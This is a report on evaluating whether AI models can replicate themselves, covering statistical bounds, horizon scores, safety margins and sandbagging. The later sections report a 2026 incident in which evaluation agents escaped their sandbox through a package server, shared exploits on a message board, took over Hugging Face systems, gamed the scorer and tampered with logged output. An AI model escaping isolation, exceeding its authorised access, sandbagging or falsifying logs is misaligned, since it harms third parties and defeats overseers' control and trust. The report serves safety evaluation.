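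An agent trying to replicate usually keeps its earlier progress when a step fails. After a failed installation, for example, it still has the rented machine and the weights on it. It loses everything only occasionally, such as when a provider closes its account. A bound that assumes the agent starts over after each failure will therefore usually understate the risk.

Both figures assume that a success rate measured from a prepared state is at least as high as the agent's rate at that point in real use, whatever had happened before. A hidden cause common to all attempts, such as a model's decision to sandbag, would break this assumption. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of passing each of two milestones and attempts each once. If the attempts are independent, it has a 1% chance of passing both. If a hidden cause makes all attempts in a campaign succeed or fail together, the chance is 10%.

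### METR's horizon score

METR's 2024 protocol combines results from many tasks into one score. It sorts tasks into seven levels by how long they take a skilled person. Level 0 covers tasks of one to four minutes, and each further level covers tasks about four times as long, up to 64 to 256 hours at level 6. The evaluator averages the success rates within each level and adds the seven averages to get *L*. The horizon in hours is

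*H* = 4^*L* / 60.

Take a model that always succeeds at levels 0, 1 and 2 and never at any higher level. Its *L* is 3, and 4³ is 64 minutes, which is where the tasks it can do end and the ones it can't do begin. Most models fade out more gradually. This is the first example in METR's protocol:

| Level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 1 | 0.94 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

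The rates add up to 3.34, so *H* is 4^3.34 / 60, or about 1.7 hours. Adding 0.5 to *L* doubles *H*, because 4^0.5 is 2. If the model's success rate rose from 50% to 100% at level 3 alone, its horizon would rise to 3.4 hours.

A score can hide poor elicitation. In another of METR's examples, the success rate is only 70% on level 1 tasks and 60% on level 2 tasks, but still 20% at level 6. METR treats this pattern as a warning sign. The horizon is 2.8 hours, but it would be 7.4 hours if better elicitation fixed only the failures at levels 1 and 2.

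The score uses average success rates, so a model that succeeds 10% of the time gets little credit. METR chose this because its tasks are mostly routine ones that an agent would have to do reliably, and an agent that succeeds at each only 10% of the time is extremely unlikely to complete dozens in a row. That reasoning works for single steps but not for an end-to-end replication test, where a 10% success rate means an average of one working copy in every ten runs.

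METR's one-hour limit from March 2024 applies to this score. METR called it very conservative and thought a model below it was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, even if the developer built a successor with up to four times the effective compute. One hour corresponds to an *L* of about 2.95, so the model in the first example is already over the limit.

METR proposed no higher threshold because it had none it felt able to defend. It now calculates horizons by fitting a curve to success rates and finding the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, so the 2024 limit doesn't carry over exactly. Under either method, the limit can't be used to clear today's leading models, but it could still be useful for small ones. Exceeding the limit doesn't show that a model is dangerous, and METR expected that the right response would often be to pause and build a better test.

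### Adding a safety margin

The evaluator adds the safety margin to the measured score, then compares the total with the threshold. METR's protocol cites the GPT-4 experiments as a rough guide to the size of the margin. In those experiments, METR (2024) found gains of 26 percentage points from OpenAI's further training and 8 from METR's own work on the agent.

METR didn't convert these gains into horizons. The table estimates the effect by taking the first example and adding the same number of percentage points at every level, up to a maximum of 100%. The 16-point row is roughly the largest gain from METR's own work that is consistent with its data.

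| Assumed gain | *L* | *H* |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.34 | 1.7 hours |
| 8 points | 3.80 | 3.2 hours |
| 16 points | 4.20 | 5.6 hours |
| 26 points | 4.64 | 10.4 hours |

If the threshold were four hours, the model would be safely below it with an 8-point margin and above it with a 16-point margin. The 26-point margin seems right for a model that hasn't been trained as an agent, and one of the two smaller margins seems right for a model that has. Adding the same margin at every level is probably too generous for the longest tasks, where this model never succeeded.

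Eli and Joel, in work connected with the risk-assessment group SaferAI, measure such gains as a multiple of training compute. If a scaffold improves a model as much as training it with five times the compute would, the scaffold is worth a factor of five. This makes different improvements comparable, but it's unclear how they combine. A scaffold worth a factor of five and fine-tuning worth a factor of four might be worth a factor of twenty together, or not much more than five if they fix the same weaknesses. Eli and Joel concluded that there wasn't enough data to forecast the gains well.

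METR (2025) published a framework text, aligned with the European Union's code of practice, that calls for "appropriate safety margins". The requirement is sensible, but evaluators still have to work out how large those margins should be.

### Margins from trends and stronger models

Evaluators can also base the margin on how quickly models improve. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which introduced METR's current measure, found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. In November 2025, METR measured a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Six months later, the horizon would be about 4.9 hours if it doubled every seven months, or about 7.6 hours if it doubled every four.

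To get an upper limit, METR used a more pessimistic calculation. It resampled its data to get a range of plausible growth rates and current horizons, and assumed that OpenAI might have had equally capable models internally for 60 days. It then took the value that only 2.5% of the projections exceeded, which was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, about five times the measured horizon. METR thought that most reasonable extrapolations of the trend would stay below 20 hours, and an expert would need more than 20 hours to set up inference that keeps running when hardware fails.

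However, a model with a 50% horizon below 20 hours could still complete some 20-hour tasks. METR expected the 80% horizon to be about a quarter of the 50% horizon. On a curve with that slope, a model with a 50% horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes would complete about 40% of 20-hour tasks, far more than the Model X claim allows. METR's conclusion therefore also depended on its view that replicating in the real world is much harder than setting up inference in a test, and that agents do worse in messy conditions than on benchmarks.

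Later results don't settle whether the margin was large enough. METR's June 2026 estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from about 11.3 hours, in line with the projection, to more than 270 hours. The gap came from how METR scored cheating, so more runs wouldn't have closed it.

A developer that hosts its own model can use a smaller margin if it retests often. Clymer of Redwood Research suggests forecasting improvements and repeating the elicitation during deployment to track them. If horizons double every four months, a developer that retests every month must allow for growth of about 19% between tests, while one that waits six months must allow for 183%.

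A stronger model's score can also serve as an upper limit. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33% of its runs on the Palisade pipeline, where GPT-5.1 had failed every time, so an evaluator could assume that GPT-5.1 might reach up to 33% with better elicitation. Unlike most margins, this limit still holds if the weaker model was sandbagging, provided that the stronger one was trying and really is better at the task. But 33% is too high to support most negative results, and this method can't set a limit for the strongest model.

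METR made a similar calculation, but to check how long a horizon its tasks could measure. It imagined a "composite" agent that did as well on each task as the best agent METR had tested on it. The composite's horizon was about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without some possibly faulty tasks. Using this as a margin for Codex-Max would be very cautious, because the composite combines every agent's luckiest results.

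### What more runs can't fix

The upper bounds assume that the test gives an able model a fair chance to succeed. To see what happens without that assumption, suppose (with invented numbers) that an evaluator initially thinks there is a 30% chance that a model can replicate. If it can, there is a 20% chance that weak elicitation hides the ability in every run and, independently, a 10% chance that sandbagging does.

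An able model then gets through the test undetected with probability

1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28,

assuming enough runs to rule out bad luck. A model that can't replicate always fails. The probability that a model which failed can replicate after all is

(0.3 × 0.28) / (0.3 × 0.28 + 0.7) ≈ 0.11.

The failed test has reduced the evaluator's belief from 30% to about 11%. More runs can't reduce it further. If an able model succeeds in 20% of runs whenever neither problem is present, the belief falls like this:

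| Failed runs | Probability that the model can replicate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 10 | 13% |
| 20 | 11% |
| 60 | 11% |

The first ten runs are worth doing. The last forty would hardly change the probability that the model can replicate, even though they would reduce the upper bound on its success rate from 14% to 5%. The evaluator would do better to spend the money for those forty runs on elicitation. If that work removed the risk of weak elicitation altogether, the probability that the model can replicate would fall to about 4%, all of it due to possible sandbagging.

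The result depends heavily on the inputs:

| Belief before the test | Chance that weak elicitation hides the ability | Chance that sandbagging hides it | Belief after the failed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | 10% | 11% |
| 30% | 0% | 10% | 4% |
| 30% | 20% | 0% | 8% |
| 30% | 50% | 10% | 19% |
| 30% | 20% | 50% | 20% |
| 5% | 20% | 10% | 1.5% |
| 70% | 20% | 10% | 40% |

The result depends most on how likely evaluators thought it was, before the test, that the model could replicate. They can't measure this probability directly, but they can estimate it from earlier versions, similar models and scores on ordinary server work. If the previous version could already replicate, 70% might be too low, and evaluators should suspect a problem with the test if the new model fails.

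Evaluators can partly measure the chance that weak elicitation hides the ability. Kaur recommends a positive control, which runs the same procedure on a model known to have the ability. METR similarly suggests trying an evaluation on a password-locked model. If a procedure brought out the ability in 16 of 20 such models, the evaluator could estimate the chance of missing it at 20%. But with only 20 models, the true figure could be from about 6% to 44%, which would put the final probability in the example between 6% and 17%. The evaluator also has to assume that the reference models resemble the one under test. Kaur notes that if a model behaves differently when it detects a test, the control will make the procedure look better than it is.

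Nobody can currently measure the chance of sandbagging. There are no confirmed natural cases from replication tests, and experiments with models trained to sandbag show how well a method detects those models, not how often other models sandbag. METR's monitor caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging in models' reasoning. If it caught the same share of real cases and never flagged an honest model, finding nothing would reduce the 11% to about 8%. If it did as badly as OpenAI's monitor did when Astra was trying to hide, finding nothing would hardly change the 11%.

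Whether 11% is low enough depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Kaur's rule is to deploy only if the odds that the model is unsafe are no more than 1 to *C*, where *C* is how many times worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay a safe one. A probability of 11% means odds of about 1 to 8. If putting lighter safeguards around a model that can replicate would be a hundred times worse than an unnecessary delay, the probability has to be below about 1%, so even the 4% from perfect elicitation is too high.

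## Judging published verdicts on replication

Few readers of a published verdict could do a calculation like Kaur's, because evaluators rarely publish the inputs. Readers usually get a conclusion, some scores and a description of the testing. These seven checks help to judge how much the conclusion can support:

| Check | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Threshold | Who is using the model, what counts as a working copy, and what success rate would be too high |
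| Scaffold | Results from more than one scaffold, including one designed for the model |
| Budget | Scores or partial progress that stopped rising well before the limit |
| Failures | Someone read the failed runs, then repaired and reran the spurious ones |
| Sandbagging | Training on demonstrations, or at least a search of the model's full reasoning |
| Safety margin | A number for what better elicitation might add, and an end date |
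| Outside team | People independent of the evaluator had enough access to try for a higher score |

The checks aren't equally important. Without a threshold, nobody can say what would prove the verdict wrong, however careful the testing was. If the scaffold was poor or the budget too small, the score is only a lower bound on the model's ability. Outside evaluators will often fail the sandbagging check, since they usually can't train the model.

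### METR on o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet

METR tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. The o1 findings appeared in that model's system card, and METR published an update on both models in January 2025. METR found no significant evidence that either model had dangerous abilities, but it didn't establish a robust upper bound on what they could do. It had access to the models for only a short time, and many of the models' failures looked fixable.

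Quoting only the first finding would turn an inconclusive test into a negative result. METR also used general autonomy tasks and the research tasks in RE-Bench, so any conclusion about replication was indirect. It tested an earlier version of o1, not the version OpenAI released or the stronger o1 pro.

By one estimate, about 70% of failures in the o1 series were essentially spurious. At that rate, an agent that succeeds in 40 of 100 runs would have 42 spurious failures among the other 60. If four in ten of those succeeded once someone corrected the mistake, as in METR's small experiment with GPT-4o, the agent's score would rise to about 57%.

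METR was right to be cautious. Two months after its update, Pan and colleagues reported that open models ranked below o1 could copy themselves.

METR's November 2025 verdict on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max does much better on the checklist. METR estimated how long an expert would need to set up durable inference, tested budgets of up to 32 million tokens, reviewed the failures and projected the model's horizon forward to allow a margin. Readers can dispute any of those numbers, which they couldn't do with the earlier verdicts because METR gave no upper bound.

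### The UK AI Security Institute's trends report

In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that success on its simplified self-replication tasks had risen from under 5% to over 60% in about two years. It still judged that models were "unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions".

The two statements are compatible. The 60% is an average over tasks, and the models did worst at the later stages. Suppose an agent succeeds 95%, 90%, 35% and 20% of the time at four stages. Its average is 60%, but with one try at each stage it would complete the chain only 6% of the time.

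The average also covers just 11 of the 20 tasks in RepliBench. AISI's executive summary leaves this out, and so does Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, so a reader of either might assume the figure covers the whole benchmark. AISI treats each task as one observation when it calculates the standard error, so with only 11 tasks the error could be as large as 15 percentage points at an average of 60%. The rise since 2023 is far too big to be noise, but a ten-point gap between two models might be noise.

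AISI doesn't set a threshold, but it says a model replicating in the real world would have to complete several actions in sequence "while remaining undetected". Most replication tests don't include a condition that strict. A model might fail this condition and still worry a developer if it could copy itself to a rented server but somebody would notice within a day.

AISI also defines self-replication as a model copying itself without being explicitly told to, but its tasks measure only ability. Its finding that no model had yet tried to replicate spontaneously is therefore separate from the task scores.

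AISI acknowledges that it often can't fine-tune the models, doesn't give them as much computation as it could, and doesn't always build a scaffold for the model under test. These limits on elicitation probably lowered some scores, since AISI has found in its cyber tests that agents solve more tasks with more tokens. AISI doesn't estimate how much higher the replication scores could be, so readers have to make their own estimate.

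AISI did more than most evaluators to check for sandbagging. It used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 transcripts from past tests and found no model reasoning about underperforming on purpose, though a few models noticed they were being evaluated and behaved differently. But AISI had also told a larger model to sandbag during a task with tools, and both the monitor and the probe were less accurate there than in simpler tests. Replication tasks also involve long work with tools, so finding no sandbagging in them is weaker evidence of its absence than finding none in answers to short questions.

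Outsiders can't easily challenge the scores, because AISI doesn't name the models. Another team could run RepliBench on a leading model, but it wouldn't know which published result to compare with its own.

The verdict seems reasonable for the models of summer 2025. They were failing at the later stages even when those stages were simplified, and the real stages would usually be harder. AISI also called its results a snapshot, and its tests covered only models released up to October 2025.

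### Recent system cards

OpenAI no longer sets a threshold for replication, so replication is easy to miss in its verdicts. In 2024 the company still reported a replication score for GPT-4o. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI classifies the models as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and below High in AI self-improvement, but has no category for replication.

A reader therefore has to infer replication ability from related abilities. The most relevant verdict is that GPT-5.6 Sol and its smaller sibling Terra could find vulnerabilities and parts of exploits but were "unable to carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks" on hardened targets. This is some evidence that Sol couldn't spread by breaking into well-defended machines, but hardly any evidence about whether it could rent a server and install a copy of itself there. Even to apply the verdict to break-ins, a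 reader would need to know what OpenAI counts as hardened, how long the agents had and whether they could work together.

METR also assessed Sol in June 2026. It concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. Neither conclusion rules out replication, because installing a model on a server is far easier than automating a research laboratory.

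METR's other conclusion, that Sol's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art, is even less useful for this purpose, because a model could be no better than the state of the art and still be able to replicate. By then Claude Opus 4.6 was producing working replicas in most of the Palisade runs that it didn't refuse.

METR had treated replication more directly in its earlier evaluation of GPT-5, in 2025, where it assessed "rogue replication" as one of three threats. It described the threat in terms of a direct risk of rapid takeover, so a model that made one working copy could still be far below the level METR had in mind. Someone comparing METR's verdict with Palisade's success rates has to allow for that difference.

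Other companies' documents address parts of the checklist. For example, Anthropic's search of its test logs counts towards the sandbagging check. Google's summary for Gemini 2.5 Pro has no verdict on replication, but a company can pass one check without publishing such a verdict.

### When a second team tries

METR has proposed having a second team try to raise the first team's score. To make this a fair check, the first team should publish its score and margin before the second one starts. Suppose the first team measures a success rate of 10%, adds a margin of 15 points for better elicitation, and concludes that the model's success rate is below 25%. If the second team reaches 20%, the verdict still holds, even though the score has doubled, because the margin covered the improvement. If it reaches 30%, the verdict was wrong.

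The second team needs at least as much access as the first, along with the first team's logs so it can start from the known failures. It should use different methods where possible, since two teams with the same scaffold may make the same mistake. If the second team also fails, the margin is more believable, but a model that sandbagged with the first team could do so again with the second.

The Palisade study is a rough substitute for such a check, because Air and colleagues tested models that other groups had also evaluated. Wizwand's *Autonomous replication on target-1 (citrusdrop) API model runs*, a page that collects benchmark results, gives the total number of runs as well as the number without a refusal:

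| Model | Released | Runs | Refused | Success when it didn't refuse | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 36 | 0 | 6% | 6% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 50 | 3 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 127 | 42 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 43 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 40 | 4 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 82 | 46 | 33% | 15% |

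The zero success rates for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 fit METR's reassuring verdict on the related GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. They support it only mildly, because Palisade used its own task and a single scaffold and was not trying to beat METR's score. GPT-5 failed all 47 attempts, but its true success rate on this task could still be as high as 6%.

The same table shows how quickly AISI's verdict became outdated. AISI based it partly on models' difficulty copying themselves to a machine and staying there. Opus 4.5, released the month after AISI's cut-off, usually failed to produce a working replica. Three months later, Opus 4.6 usually succeeded. Palisade's servers were easy targets, but Opus 4.6 had little trouble getting a copy running, and a developer still relying on AISI's verdict in early 2026 would have needed a new test.

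### Warning signs before the Hugging Face intrusion

A model's conduct outside a test can also contradict a verdict. In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation in which each agent must exploit a particular vulnerability in a program and retrieve a hidden string. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other, but agents got out through flaws in a server that supplied their software packages. They found login details exposed online and took control of parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July.

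In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' behaviour for METR and Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents used an improvised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran an internal research model, and about 5% ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

The intrusion does not necessarily refute OpenAI's verdict on Sol. In its August report on the incident, OpenAI wrote that agents can "successfully attack hardened production environments", which sounds like exactly what Sol had been unable to do, but the internal model carried out most of the attack. One Sol agent reproduced an exploit that others had already found, ran code on a Hugging Face server and obtained temporary credentials, but failed to get broader access. That is consistent with a model that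 can carry out parts of an attack but not the whole.

The verdict may still have misled readers about the risk, because the agents worked as a group. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. Some agents took on experiments that were likely to ruin their own runs, because the results would help the others. Most replication tests would miss this because they test single agents. If many copies of a model could share what they learned, the success rate of one isolated agent would understate what the model could do.

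Cooperation also affects the statistics. An evaluator who calculated an upper bound from those ExploitGym runs would have treated them as independent, even though the agents were trading exploits.

For the internal model, outsiders had no verdict to check, since OpenAI didn't intend to release it. The evaluation that was supposed to measure its cyber ability was the one it broke out of. OpenAI did have earlier signs of what its agents could do, but they came from how agents behaved during training and testing, not from scores:

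- On 8 May, an agent with an impossible spreadsheet task tried to break through the package server to reach the internet, and failed.
- By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through a flaw in that server. An internal team saw disallowed internet access at around the same time.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the research network. The staff on call advised that stopping the evaluation wasn't necessary.
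- On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the server. OpenAI fixed the flaws it knew about and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July.

The next day, agents were on the internet again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

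The scores could have been misleading. No OpenAI model has solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and some are probably impossible. These 198 tasks make up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An evaluator who looked only at scores would have seen failures on many of the tasks where agents were breaking out of their environment. OpenAI also found that agents given more reasoning tokens were more likely to join the board, so a test that allowed few tokens might have missed the behaviour completely.

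Even reading the logs might not have been enough. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts in which an agent had tampered with a command so that the recorded output was false. These cases were small, obvious experiments, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones. OpenAI's account is more reassuring, since it reports that none of the tampering OpenAI observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two accounts may describe different records. Until that is clear, an evaluator who sorts failed runs by reading transcripts should keep a separate record that the agent can't reach.

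### Whether the agents replicated

Neither OpenAI's narrative of the intrusion nor the timeline by Wijk and colleagues describes an agent copying model weights to another machine or starting a copy of itself there. The events they describe therefore don't include replication by the usual definition.

The agents completed something like the first step of replication. They ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and used a poorly protected cloud machine as a base. But the models that chose the commands stayed on OpenAI's computers. The software the agents put on the Hugging Face servers was a small script that fetched new instructions every five seconds.

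The attack could therefore be stopped from one place, which would not have been possible if the agents had replicated. Around 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same time. Wijk and colleagues think an unexpected external process killed them. Activity had already dropped sharply by the time Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents.

Agents kept projects going beyond a single run. The agent that started the main message board gave its notes to another with the same task and a larger budget, which then coordinated hundreds of others. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to the package server. OpenAI had started these agents as new runs, so the work continued without anyone copying a model.

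None of this shows that the agents were unable to replicate. Their goal was to get a passing score on ExploitGym, mostly by tricking the automated scorer, and copying themselves to someone else's server wouldn't obviously have helped. The outside investigation mainly covered 7 to 13 July, and none of its seven questions was about replication. But copying a leading model's weights would have meant moving a very large file, which someone would probably have noticed.

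The intrusion has changed at least one investigator's expectations. In a personal essay from August 2026, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra predicted that agents would probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting rogue deployment inside an AI company within six months. METR had found in early 2026 that models couldn't keep such a deployment going against a determined effort to shut it down. If Cotra is right, that finding will be out of date within about a year of being made.

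### Checking conduct after a verdict

After the intrusion, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. That is a large improvement in behaviour, but the 0% is no evidence that Astra lacks the ability to break out. OpenAI later added a similar warning about its alignment tests to the Astra system card: "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

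Test conditions also matter. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and scaffold from its commercial products. That result helps predict how the product will behave for customers. But a thief could run the model without either, so a verdict about a stolen model shouldn't be based on tests that include them.

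Conduct is a better check on a verdict when outsiders can investigate it. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. Wijk and colleagues had some of this access. In six days at OpenAI, they went through about 1,300 transcripts, mostly by having Sol agents read them, and spoke to nine researchers. Relying on Sol was a weakness because they couldn't rule out that it had misled them about what other agents had done.

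They couldn't run the internal model that led the attack, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. With the access METR asks for, an outside team could have run an end-to-end replication test on that model in an isolated network and found out whether it could copy itself when told to.
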